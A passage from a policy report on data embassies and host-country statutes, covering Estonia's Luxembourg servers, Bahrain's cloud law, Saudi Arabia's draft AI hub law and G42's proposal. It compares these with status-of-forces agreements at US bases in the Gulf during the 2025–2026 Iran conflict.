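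The disagreement matters more for countries outside the agreement. A treaty binds only its parties, so a Russian intelligence service that broke into the servers would not violate the Estonia–Luxembourg agreement. Estonia would need a rule that also binds Russia. Rachovitsa looks for one in diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty. Diplomatic law would be the most useful for data in transit, because Article 40 of the Vienna Convention obliges third states to protect official communications that cross their territory. But that article was written for diplomatic missions, and Luxembourg's commentary makes it harder to argue that the server room is one.

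Luxembourg deputy Fernand Kartheiser wanted to settle such questions by updating the international conventions on diplomatic relations. On the day of the vote, he tabled a motion asking the government to seek these updates, with the Estonian agreement as a partial model.

### Foreign vendors

Nighat (2026) argues in *Data embassies* that the Estonian project was never fully sovereign because it relied on private companies. Microsoft helped show that it was technically viable, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported the cloud infrastructure. In Nighat's view, a data embassy depends on the treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of private companies, and fails if any of these fails.

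Houtsch's comparison with the public cloud, made seven years earlier, is a partial reply. Estonia owns the equipment and controls who enters the room. A cloud provider can close an account, but a manufacturer usually cannot repossess a server it has sold. The registers also had little exposure to remote interference under the original plan, in which the center would have no link to the internet, according to the Luxembourg committee.

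Ownership does not make Estonia independent of suppliers. Servers need spare parts and security updates, and a foreign government could forbid a vendor to supply them. Article 5 protects Estonia's software licenses from legal process in Luxembourg, but it cannot make a company in another country renew them. Ownership does give Estonia time to find another supplier, which is valuable for a backup.

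### Why the arrangement suits a backup

Most of the agreement's weaknesses matter little for a small, encrypted copy. If Luxembourg seized the servers, Estonia would lose some hardware but could make another copy from the originals. If Luxembourg cut the power for a week, services in Estonia would keep running. Estonia would suffer serious harm only if it lost both the original registers and the Luxembourg copy at about the same time.

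Encryption helps only if Estonia keeps the keys outside the server room in Luxembourg. It also cannot keep them all in Tallinn, because if Estonia were occupied, the government in exile would have a copy of the data that it could not read.

The rest of the protection comes from the choice of host. Luxembourg is in the EU and NATO with Estonia, has no obvious use for Estonian pension records and would damage its own data center business by seizing them. Nighat, writing critically, similarly argues that the model would have failed without Luxembourg's stability, EU law and Estonia's long investment in digital government. A country without those advantages would get much less from the same ten-article agreement.

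### From a backup to a running government

Estonia is expanding the role of its sites abroad under a strategy to run the government's essential digital services from other countries during an occupation (Cerulus and O'Regan, November 2026). *NATO state drawing up doomsday plan after sealing border with Russia* (Cole, 2026) describes the goal as "doomsday resilience". Tõnu Grünberg, one of the strategy's architects, said all core services would have to stay fully operational. Estonia is building secure applications for Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and a state platform, and the transfer to the data embassy and other European sites is under way.

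Estonia's original concept already included operating services from abroad if necessary, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. But a running service is much harder to protect than a stored copy. A working register has to decrypt records to answer queries, so its machines need access to the keys, whereas a stored copy can stay encrypted. Citizens also need a network connection to the service, so the room can no longer be protected by keeping it off the internet. And once the servers in Tallinn have gone, a power cut in Luxembourg would stop the Estonian government services running there.

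Nighat's objection applies more strongly to the commercial clouds. The 2017 agreement covers a space that Luxembourg provides and equipment that Estonia owns, so it would not protect Estonian services on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers elsewhere in Europe. Cerulus and O'Regan noted that a Microsoft outage on November 12, 2026, hit companies and governments around the world. Spreading the services over several providers and countries is Estonia's best protection against such failures. It also partly makes up for the treaty's gaps, because a host that cuts the power to one site cannot stop a service already running in another country.

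## Gulf offers to host data under foreign law

Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg protects one government's servers in one room. Governments and companies in the Gulf want to offer similar protection to many customers. A Bahraini law puts foreign customers' data under their home country's law. Saudi Arabia has drafted a more elaborate law, and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is pitching "digital embassies" to foreign governments.

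### How a host statute works

After a host country passes its statute, its government usually still has to approve the countries, providers or data centers that may use it. Once it does, anyone who wants a customer's files should have to ask the authorities of the customer's home country. If a Swiss bank stored client records in the Gulf on these terms, a Swiss court could order their disclosure directly, but a prosecutor in the host country would have to ask the Swiss authorities, who would decide whether to grant access.

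According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a treaty like Estonia's offers strong inviolability, but a host can enact a statute more quickly. The host can also amend or repeal a statute more quickly, whereas Luxembourg has to give Estonia 24 months' notice. After a repeal, the customer's government usually can't claim that the host broke a treaty.

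The customer itself might still be able to bring a claim under its contract or, if it had invested in the host country, under an investment treaty such as the one between the United States and Bahrain, in force since 2001. But those claims normally lead to compensation, which would not restore the protection. The Vienna Convention would not replace that protection either. Partners at the law firm Baker Botts wrote in Bloomberg Law that relying only on diplomatic and consular treaties to protect a data embassy "would be risky".

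### Bahrain's 2018 cloud law

Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 was part of a plan to build a digital economy. Mogielnicki (2020) traces the plan to an April 2017 policy that moved government computing toward the cloud. A data protection law followed in July 2018, and then the decree, which covers cloud services for foreign parties. According to an article on Bahrain's data embassy law by the Gulf law firm Al Tamimi & Company, the decree's stated purpose is to encourage foreigners to use and invest in cloud computing in Bahraini data centers.

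The protection covers "overseas consumers" of cloud services, meaning people who live in a foreign state and organizations incorporated there. Under Article 3, their data in Bahrain is subject to the law of their home state and the jurisdiction of its courts and other authorities. One Bahraini server could therefore hold files governed by several countries' laws. A foreign company might lose this protection if it bought the service through a Bahraini subsidiary, because the customer would then be a Bahraini company.

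Bahrain controls who can use the arrangement. The World Economic Forum describes a system of designated cloud environments with case-by-case approvals. Article 3 protects only data, not the building, the chips or the staff, so a Bahraini court that could not order a provider to disclose a file might still be able to seize the provider's servers for a debt.

Bahrain can also change the law quickly. The preamble to *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), in the Ministry of Legal Affairs' translation, invokes Article 38 of the constitution, which lets the king issue urgent decrees with the force of law while parliament is not sitting. Such a decree is binding in the meantime but lapses unless parliament later confirms it. The king could use the same route to narrow the protection before foreign customers had time to react.

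At least two jurisdictions have received the law's protection. The World Economic Forum reports that Bahrain allows data in its cloud centers to remain under Swiss law. According to *In line with the visit of the Prime Minister of Bermuda*, from Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority, Bahrain announced during a visit by Premier David Burt that it was giving Bermuda sovereignty over its subscribers' data in Bahraini centers. Bermuda is a British territory and generally needs London's authority to conclude treaties, so a host-country statute suits it well. Neither example shows how much data customers have moved to Bahrain, or whether a Bahraini court would refuse a local prosecutor access to it.

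### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator held a public consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law from April 14 to May 14, 2025, according to its notice (CST, 2025). The ten-page draft describes three kinds of hub, each of which is a data center or a clearly separated part of one.

| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest government | An approved operator | A service provider |
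| Agreement between states | Required | Required | Not necessarily required |
| Whose law governs | The guest state's | The guest state's | For customers' content, the law of an approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |

A Private Hub most resembles Estonia's server room. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". That is broader than Estonia's agreement, which gives individuals no immunity. But the bilateral agreement would define "appropriate", so a guest would get only what it negotiated. The statute would mainly help by giving Saudi police and judges a domestic law to follow when dealing with the site.

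Extended Hubs are meant for large AI and cloud companies. The guest government would have to guarantee that the company running the hub complied with applicable laws and with international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity. If the company were American, the US government would have to vouch for its conduct to Saudi Arabia, which it might hesitate to do for a business it does not control.

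Saudi Arabia would approve a "designated foreign state" for a Virtual Hub without necessarily signing an agreement with that state, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The state's courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over customer content, which includes software, data, text and images. They could issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve the content, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*.

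An AI company that rented space in a Virtual Hub could probably count its model weights as customer content. This is less clear if the company ran the hub itself, since the weights would then belong to the provider, not a customer. In either case, the exclusive foreign jurisdiction covers content, not chips. To protect its chips, a company would need the broader immunities of a Private Hub, which the draft reserves for governments.

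### How Saudi Arabia could intervene or end a hub

Saudi authorities would keep the power to "take action" over a Virtual Hub, under Saudi or international law. They could use it if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. The wording is broad enough to cover suspending a service. For example, if a customer ran military software in a Virtual Hub during a war in which Saudi Arabia was neutral, the other side could press Riyadh to shut the service down, and the draft would give Riyadh legal grounds to do it.

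The Council of Ministers, Saudi Arabia's cabinet, could also terminate any agreement or approval in order to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or because diplomatic relations with a guest country had ended. The rule for embassies is nearly the opposite, since the host must keep protecting them after a break in relations. A government negotiating a Private Hub could ask for a similar promise in its bilateral agreement. But under a general clause, nothing in the draft should prejudice Saudi security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty, so the guest would want the agreement to state that it prevails over the statute.

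Law firms disagree about how long protection would last after termination. Pinsent Masons describes a period of 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows it, without distinguishing between the hubs. Al Tamimi & Company (2025) reads Article 9 of the draft as applying the 120 days to Virtual Hubs and leaving the period for Private and Extended Hubs to the bilateral agreement. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* similarly gives "an agreed period or up to 120 days", depending on the hub. The distinction by hub is more plausible, because Private and Extended Hubs need a bilateral agreement anyway and the two governments can settle the period in it.

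The 120-day grace period is a reasonable time for moving stored data. A single 100-gigabit line running at full speed could carry about 130 petabytes in that time, far more than most governments' registers would fill. Moving would be harder for a customer that had come for computing power, because it would also need replacement chips and electricity, and a large data center can take years to build. The grace period extends legal protection but does not guarantee that the machines will have power while the customer copies its files.

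### Why the Saudi law is still a draft

Saudi Arabia did not appear to have enacted the law by early December 2026, almost nineteen months after the consultation closed. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. The law firm CMS also says in its undated guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, that the draft "has not been enacted to date".

In the meantime, Saudi Arabia's cabinet declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and regulators issued a series of other policies and consultations, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026). One possible reason for the delay is that the law became less urgent. Analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that embassy-like status was supposed to help the kingdom obtain American AI chips that export controls would otherwise have blocked. The United States then scrapped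 those controls, and Nvidia announced a deal to supply 18,000 advanced chips to a Saudi state-owned buyer before the law had passed. If chips were the main aim, Saudi Arabia had less reason to give up jurisdiction.

### G42's Digital Embassies and Greenshield

In January 2026, G42 announced Digital Embassies and Greenshield together. Digital Embassies is a proposed framework of agreements between governments that would settle in advance whose law governs the data and systems at a site. Greenshield is a set of technical controls operated by Core42, G42's infrastructure subsidiary. It covers logins and access rights, data handling, security, audit records and continuity.

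Only the agreements could limit what the host's authorities may lawfully do. Greenshield might stop a Core42 employee from reading a guest's files, and strong encryption might stop the UAE's police from reading them, but neither would make it unlawful for the police to take the machines. The UAE itself would have to promise not to take them, because G42 can't make that promise on the country's behalf. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, endorsed the plan in G42's announcement, which shows political support but creates no immunity.

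G42 compares sovereignty under its model to "a flag that travels with a workload", but the comparison works poorly when the workload crosses a border. Core42 has AI clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE, and an agreement between the UAE and Kenya, for example, would not bind the United States or France. Kenya would need a separate agreement with each country its workload might move to. G42 limits its legal claim to "agreed Digital Embassy environments", a much narrower claim than the flag comparison implies.

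No state is publicly known to have signed a Digital Embassy agreement with the UAE. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that G42 was still trying to persuade governments at the time of the launch. The closest thing to a commitment came on January 19, 2026, when the leaders of the UAE and India directed their teams to "explore the possibility" of digital embassies between the two countries, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, described the idea to reporters as a secure repository for data, according to The Tribune's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'*.

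In October 2026, G42 and five of its portfolio companies also signed memoranda of understanding with the Greek government and Greek partners (Yovchev 2026, *G42 in Greece*). Memoranda between a company and a government can start a project, but they can't exempt Greek servers from the UAE's courts and police.

### Planning for a host that fails or runs short

The World Economic Forum published its framework for digital embassies with the consultancy Bain & Company in May 2026. The framework is non-binding guidance for negotiators and covers political commitment, the legal agreement, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. One principle would let the guest use end-to-end encryption without giving keys to an intermediary.

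The Forum recommends tested plans for disruptions in the host country, covering energy, networks, cyberattacks and supply chains, and drills in which operators move services elsewhere. It warns that diplomatic tension can interrupt cross-border access, so a guest should be able to leave without rebuilding its systems around another provider's technology.

The Forum also warns that a host's own users might suddenly need the electricity or computing capacity it has promised to a foreigner, a problem that the Bahraini and Saudi schemes leave to negotiation. It suggests "clear, time-bound protections" against such surges in demand, but doesn't specify how long they should last or who would enforce them. The conflict could be severe in the Gulf, where air conditioning drives up electricity use in summer and cities depend on desalinated water. By the Forum's figures, the largest AI sites may draw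 up to 5 million gallons of water a day, about as much as a city of 50,000 people. If a desalination plant failed in August, a government would find it very hard to keep cooling foreign servers while its citizens were short of water.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), published the same month, gives more attention to political pressure. It distinguishes four levels of ambition. A state can store a backup abroad, run essential systems there after a failure at home, deliver whole public services from there, or use foreign computing capacity that it could never build itself. At the last level, the Institute warns, a host's legal guarantees may not fully address embargoes, a provider's decisions or "compute allocation". The mention of compute allocation is the closest the paper comes to the Forum's point about demand surges.

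The Institute argues that a host could apply pressure without openly breaking its promises. In a trade dispute, it could use tariffs, regulatory delays or compliance checks to make access slower or more expensive. When a system abroad stops working, the guest may be unable to tell a technical fault from a political act. For example, a host could cut the power to punish a guest and call it grid maintenance.

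The two papers together suggest a partial remedy. The Forum proposes independent oversight, perhaps by a joint commission, to review monitoring data and audit results. If the guest also had access to the grid operator's logs, it would have a better chance of proving that a power cut was deliberate. The Institute recommends joint exercises to prepare for sanctions, economic coercion and armed conflict, and spreading systems over several jurisdictions where feasible. The exercises would reveal weaknesses early, but only sites in other jurisdictions would keep a service running after the host had cut it off.

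### Jurisdiction without control

One argument for the Gulf offers is speed, but their record on it is mixed. Bahrain could extend its law to Swiss and Bermudian customers without negotiating a treaty for each. The Saudi draft law has already been pending longer than many bilateral agreements take to negotiate, and two of its three types of hub would still require such an agreement.

Capacity is a better argument for the Gulf offers. The Institute finds that most countries can't pay for all the AI infrastructure they need, while Gulf states have land, energy and capital, and the UAE is building a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Even a weak host statute is an improvement for a country that would otherwise rent servers from an ordinary foreign cloud, because the country's data would be abroad either way and the statute would at least give that country's courts authority over disclosure.

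Continuity is a good reason to keep a backup in the Gulf. Ukraine had few arrangements in place before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so it relied on emergency help from technology companies for much of the work of moving government data and services abroad. But a guest that goes abroad for capacity may have nothing at home to fall back on, in which case it loses the service altogether if the host fails. The Gulf also has its own risks, since drones and other munitions had damaged data centers across the Middle East shortly before the Institute's paper appeared.

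The main objection is that the host keeps physical control of the data center even when foreign law governs the data. Bahrain's law or a Saudi Virtual Hub could give a customer useful legal protection against local demands for its files, but much weaker protection against losing the equipment. Neither scheme's rules on foreign jurisdiction would require the host to keep supplying electricity, water or a network connection. A Private Hub could be better on all three counts, but only if the guest secured those terms in the bilateral agreement.

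Defenders of the offers can answer that every cloud customer depends on somebody else's power station, and that a Gulf state has a reputation with other customers to protect. Reputation is a weaker safeguard while the business is small, because the host has little revenue at risk if it breaks its promises to one customer. The Institute considers it unclear whether foreign governments will bring enough work to justify large investments.

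A host would have more to lose if the other country also held its data. The UAE and India are discussing embassies "between" them, so each might hold the other's data. That would restore some of the reciprocity that protects ordinary embassies, provided each side hosted something the other could not quickly replace. If both sent only encrypted backups, seizing the other's servers would do little damage. If India ran live services in Abu Dhabi and the UAE kept only a spare copy in India, the UAE would have most of the leverage.

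## Status-of-forces agreements at US bases in the Gulf

The Gulf states that now offer to host foreign data have hosted US forces for decades. Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all let the United States use bases there. Since February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran has struck bases in all five countries. *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026) reported that Iran's attacks were still going on in mid-November. Agreements between the United States and its hosts can settle which courts may try an American soldier, but they have not stopped the hosts from deciding, sometimes within days, whether American aircraft may take off.

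### What a SOFA settles

A status-of-forces agreement (SOFA) exempts foreign troops from some of the host's laws. The United States has some form of SOFA with more than 100 countries, according to the *Report on Status of Forces Agreements* (2015) by the International Security Advisory Board, which advises the State Department. About half of those countries use the agreement that NATO members signed in 1951 or a version of it. No Gulf state is among them, but the NATO text is public and shows how the usual clauses work.

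Criminal jurisdiction is the Pentagon's first concern. Under the NATO agreement, if an act is a crime under only one country's law, only that country may try it. If it is a crime under both, the United States has the first right to try its soldiers for acts on duty and for offenses against American forces or property. The host has the first right in other cases, such as a bar fight or a murder off base. It must give "sympathetic consideration" to an American request to waive that right, and in practice the United States usually gets jurisdiction.

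Some other agreements, often brief exchanges of diplomatic notes, give troops the same status as an embassy's administrative and technical staff. The host country's criminal courts cannot try troops with this status, even for crimes committed off duty. US troops in Afghanistan had this status in March 2012, when an American soldier allegedly killed Afghan civilians. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of Forces Agreement (SOFA)* (2012), this status gave the United States jurisdiction over the prosecution.

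Immunity from civil suits usually covers only official acts, so a local driver could sue a soldier who hit his car while off duty. If soldiers damage property while on duty, the owner can bring a claim through a set procedure. Under the NATO agreement, the host country settles the claim as if its own forces had done the damage, and the sending country normally pays 75% of the cost if it alone was responsible.

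The NATO agreement lets troops enter with a military identity card and travel orders instead of a passport and visa. They can import equipment and reasonable quantities of supplies duty-free. The United States also seeks exemption from local taxes but generally accepts that it must pay for services, which can include electricity from a local utility. SOFAs can also settle who controls entry to US facilities, which radio frequencies the forces may use and whether they may carry weapons. A NATO member can withdraw from the 1951 agreement on one year's notice.

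SOFAs normally also cover the Defense Department's civilian employees and soldiers' families. They rarely protect contractors from local courts, and the NATO agreement does not. A later agreement with Afghanistan exempted US contractors from many taxes and regulations but left Afghanistan with exclusive criminal and civil jurisdiction over them. The advisory board named only one arrangement that kept contractors out of the host's criminal courts, an early order by the US-led occupation authority in Iraq.

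### Status, access and defense

In the Gulf, a separate basing agreement, usually called a defense cooperation agreement, lets US forces use a site. Permission to use a base doesn't oblige the United States to defend the host. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Related Issues Concerning International Security Agreements* explains that the United States has traditionally made promises to fight for another country in treaties approved by the Senate. It treats basing rights and the legal status of troops as more technical matters.

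Gulf states have sought firmer US defense commitments but received only partial ones. In 2023, Bahrain and the United States agreed to regard aggression against either as "a matter of grave concern" and to develop responses to it. That agreement required notice to Congress but not its approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bahrain* (2026). After an Israeli air strike on Doha in September 2025, President Trump promised by executive order to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. A later president could revoke that order unilaterally.

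The operator of an AI campus would also need to negotiate these promises separately. It could win immunity for its staff without getting a firm right to run the machines or a commitment from anyone to shoot down incoming drones.

### Bahrain: two notices to leave

Bahrain has the longest public record of the five hosts. It was the first Gulf state to sign a status-of-forces agreement, in 1971, according to AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the region. The agreement gives the United States criminal jurisdiction over US troops, while Bahrain keeps civil jurisdiction except over official acts.

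In the 1970s, the US Navy rented its facilities from the Bahraini government under a 1971 agreement that either side could end on a year's notice. Bahrain gave notice in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, as Bartholomew and Atherton recalled in *Action Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs*, a 1977 State Department paper. The United States kept the base by agreeing to raise its rent from $600,000 to $4 million a year and meeting some of Bahrain's concerns about criminal jurisdiction over sailors. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Bahrain to the Department of State*, Bahrain's foreign minister told the US ambassador that the whole cabinet had taken part in the decision to withdraw the notice. He wanted the two governments to settle the matter through confidential notes.

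In June 1975, Bahrain asked the US Navy to leave within two years. According to another State Department telegram, the foreign minister praised the relationship and was extremely reluctant to use the termination clause formally, but he said a permanent American presence was politically unsupportable at home and in the region.

By 1977, the United States and Bahrain were discussing a less visible arrangement. The flagship would no longer be based in Bahrain but could visit for at least four months a year. A support staff of 75, down from 82, would stay, and the Navy's regional command would have "no ostensible connection" with the country beyond the visits. The Navy stayed, and Bahrain later became the headquarters of its Fifth Fleet.

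This history is fairly encouraging for a guest, because the notice period gave both governments time to bargain. But the rent in Bahrain rose almost sevenfold, which shows how a host can demand more money once a guest depends on a site. A company that had just installed several billion dollars' worth of chips would find it hard to refuse a similar increase. Hosts elsewhere have gone through with evictions, as Uzbekistan did at Karshi-Khanabad in 2005.

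The present defense cooperation agreement between the United States and Bahrain dates from October 28, 1991. The two countries renewed it in 2017 for 15 years, so it should run until 2032. The State Department's six-page *Defense, agreement between the United States of America and Bahrain*, published in 1997, contains an earlier agreement that the two governments signed in January 1991, days before the US-led campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

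Even the end date of the October agreement has been uncertain. When it appeared due for renewal in 2011, Al Arabiya's *US and Bahrain renew defense pact* relayed a Washington Post report that the two governments had secretly agreed nine years earlier to extend it to 2016. Pentagon officials declined to confirm the dates.

### Kuwait, Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States has traditionally kept its defense cooperation agreements in the Gulf classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026). Outsiders therefore usually know when an agreement began and roughly what it covers, but not how either side can end it early.

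Kuwait signed its agreement in September 1991, months after a US-led coalition expelled Iraqi troops. The United States kept more than 13,000 military personnel there in 2019 and stored equipment for use elsewhere in the region, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kuwait* (2019). Some of the personnel work at Ali Al Salem, a Kuwaiti air base.

Qatar built Al Udeid Air Base in the 1990s, when its own air force was tiny, and has since spent billions of dollars expanding it for American use. Its defense cooperation agreement with the United States dates from 1992. The two countries renewed it for ten years in 2013 and reportedly agreed on another ten in early 2024.

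The UAE first signed an agreement with the United States in 1994. The UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation* lists joint training, stored American equipment and arms transfers among the agreement's subjects. The two countries signed an updated version in 2017. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Ahram Online's *US, UAE strike new defense accord* said it set "the magnitude and conditions" of the US presence. The new agreement took effect two years later, according to the White House's *Joint Statement from U.S. National Security Advisor Ambassador John Bolton and UAE* (2019). The Pentagon's wording suggests the UAE negotiated a limit on American numbers, but neither government published one. US forces work at Emirati military facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2019). The main one is Al Dhafra Air Base near Abu Dhabi.

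Saudi Arabia's arrangements are the hardest to trace. US combat aircraft left Prince Sultan Air Base in 2003, and American forces returned in 2019. One of the older published texts, the State Department's *Construction of military facilities*, extended a 1965 construction agreement and does not cover the terms of the current US troop presence. The two countries signed a Strategic Defense Agreement in November 2025, but the White House released only a summary.

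At Al Udeid, Al Dhafra and Prince Sultan, US forces share bases that belong to the host countries' militaries. On shared bases, the host's troops normally control the outer gates, and American security forces guard the US areas inside. In Bahrain, the US Navy guards its own compound, but Bahraini police control the surrounding streets of the capital, Manama. In both cases, the host can turn back a food truck or a visiting engineer without entering the areas American troops guard.

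Iraq's 2008 agreement with the United States, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iraq Withdrawal/Status of Forces Agreement* (2011), is public and gives some idea of what the secret Gulf agreements may contain. Iraq owned every building and fixed structure on the bases, including those the Americans had built, and had the first right to try US contractors. Either side could end the agreement on a year's notice. The agreement barred the use of Iraqi land, sea or air to attack other countries. Several Gulf hosts have acted as if their own agreements contain a similar clause, whether or not they do.

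### Al Udeid during the closure of 2017

The host's neighbors can also strain a base. On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. They closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border. Qatar still wanted the Americans at Al Udeid, so its agreement with the United States was not in dispute.

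American aircraft kept flying from the base. But on June 9, the Pentagon said the dispute was hindering its planning for longer-term operations, and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said it was hampering the campaign against the Islamic State. Qatar brought in food by air and sea, partly from Turkey and Iran, and rerouted cargo from Dubai's main port through Oman. The closure lasted until January 2021.

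Al Udeid probably operated so well during the closure because Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain also hosted US forces and wanted them to keep flying. Those neighbors would have had no similar reason to accommodate a commercial data center in Qatar. Even if Qatar had kept every promise to the operator, the center's spare parts would have taken the same detours as other cargo.

### Permission to use bases and airspace against Iran

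The US military calls the permissions it needs from other countries "access, basing and overflight", according to IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases*. In 2025 and 2026, Gulf governments granted or withheld these permissions depending on the operation and their own interests.

In spring 2025, after Trump threatened to bomb Iran, four Gulf states refused to let US aircraft attack from their territory or airspace. A senior US official named them as Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait in Middle East Eye's *Gulf states refuse to be launching pad for any US attacks*. The ban also covered refueling and rescue flights. The United States massed B-2 bombers at Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, but the B-2s that bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June flew from Missouri. Iran still retaliated against Al Udeid, a US base in Qatar. It signaled the attack in advance,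 and defenders intercepted most of the missiles, according to AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*.

In January 2026, Saudi Arabia and the UAE again refused to let the United States use their airspace, this time publicly, according to Annahar's *UAE and Saudi will not allow Trump to use airspace* (2026). Alhurra's *Iran's Strikes on the Gulf States* reports that Qatar, Kuwait and Oman also refused, and that the refusals covered bases, refueling and logistical support. Saudi Arabia had signed its Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States only about two months earlier.

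When the war began on February 28, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar insisted that their bases not be used as launchpads, according to Middle East Eye. MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026) reports that Iran still hit bases in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE within 48 hours, while their governments maintained that their territory was not part of the US operations.

Saudi Arabia then became more willing to help. In March, after attacks on its energy facilities and its capital, it agreed to let US forces use King Fahd Air Base in the west of the country, according to Kurdistan24's *Saudi Arabia Allows U.S. Use of King Fahd Air Base Amid Tensions*. IntelliNews reported that the kingdom had also let American aircraft fly from Prince Sultan Air Base in support of the war and cross Saudi airspace from neighboring countries.

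Saudi Arabia withdrew that help in early May, after Trump announced "Project Freedom" on social media, a plan to get ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively closed. Frustrated by the announcement, Saudi Arabia suspended American access to Prince Sultan and to its airspace, and Kuwait also suspended access, according to Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access to airspace*. Trump abruptly dropped the plan. One US official said that geography sometimes left no alternative route. Saudi Arabia and Jordan were critical for basing, Kuwait for overflight, and Oman for overflight and naval logistics.

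Much of this record comes from unnamed officials, and hosts may have allowed more in private than they admitted in public. But Saudi Arabia and the UAE refused publicly in January, and the suspension in May had a visible result. The United States also seems to have accepted that its hosts could refuse, since it moved its bombers in 2025 and gave up the operation in 2026.

Legal status made little difference to either outcome. Saudi Arabia did not have to arrest an American or enter an American building to stop Project Freedom. A host country could likewise stop a data center's work without violating any immunity of its staff or premises.

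### What a data center operator could borrow

The advisory board observes that a SOFA's financial and administrative clauses often matter most from day to day. They are also the easiest to adapt to a data center.

Contractor status would probably bring tax and licensing relief, but not immunity from arrest. The standard US template for new SOFAs exempts contractors from taxes but leaves them under local jurisdiction. The board recommends seeking immunity for contractors case by case, perhaps only for nonprofits that have strong government links and do mission-critical work. A commercial AI company would fit that description poorly, even with Pentagon contracts.

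A host would also have a good reason to refuse immunity for the company's ordinary engineers, because if it could not try an engineer for a serious assault, perhaps no court could. US federal courts can try Defense Department contractors for serious crimes committed abroad under the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, so those crimes can still be punished if the host gives up the cases. The Act does not cover a company's staff merely because they work at an American-owned site.

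Duty-free import of spare parts would be more useful and less controversial, but customs officials can misapply an exemption. The US SOFA with Australia exempted US contractors from customs duties, but Australian officials had not expected an express delivery company to count as a contractor and charged it anyway. The dispute caused long delays and significant costs. A data center could avoid a similar dispute if its agreement named the carriers and types of equipment covered and the host gave its customs offices clear instructions beforehand.

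An agreement on entry would also help, because a site needs technicians who can install equipment such as pumps. The host could approve a list of technicians in advance and promise to admit them within a day, even during a political dispute. Estonian technicians can use EU free movement to reach Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, but American engineers have no comparable right to enter the UAE.

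An operator could also copy the claims procedure. If a fuel tank leaked onto a neighbor's land, the neighbor could recover money from a fund or insurer named in the agreement. The host could then more easily promise that its courts would not seize servers to pay the claim.

These clauses affect customs, tax and immigration agencies, which are often absent from the negotiations and unwilling to give up revenue or authority. Hosts also resent one-sided terms. In separate agreements with Israel and the Philippines, the United States promised that, on request, it would ask its own authorities to waive jurisdiction over those countries' military personnel in the United States, except where important American interests were involved. Washington could offer a Gulf host a similarly modest promise covering the host's technicians at data centers in the United States.

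### What does not carry over

Unlike a US base, a data center would not have American troops on site. If Saudi Arabia tried to seize the US area at Prince Sultan, it would have to confront armed US troops and risk war with the United States. Private guards at an AI campus would work under local law and probably need local licenses for their weapons, so the host's police could order them to stand aside. Posting US troops there would make a seizure riskier for the host, but it would require the host's consent and give an enemy such as Iran a stronger reason to attack.

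The host also wants a base for its own defense. US Central Command said that American and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles aimed at US forces, Israel and Arab partners during the conflict, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Gulf government that expelled those forces would lose some of its protection. The advisory board finds that American leverage in SOFA talks is greatest when a host faces a serious threat and strongly wants US help. An AI campus would provide less leverage because it would not defend the host against attack, though shutting it down would hurt a host that ran its own hospitals or ministries on the same machines.

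The war has made the defense bargain less certain even for bases. Iran appears to have attacked them partly to make the hosts reconsider their ties with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Repairs to the base in Bahrain may cost $400 million, and in September the head of the US Navy said the Navy would not return to full operation there anytime soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Base or Not to Base* describes a growing case for moving US forces farther from Iran's missiles. The Navy has already moved much of its supply work to Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away. An AI company could move its data that far in days or weeks, but it would have to leave behind the buildings and power supply of a gigawatt campus.

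## Bases cut off from water and power: Guantánamo in 1964 and Incirlik in 2016

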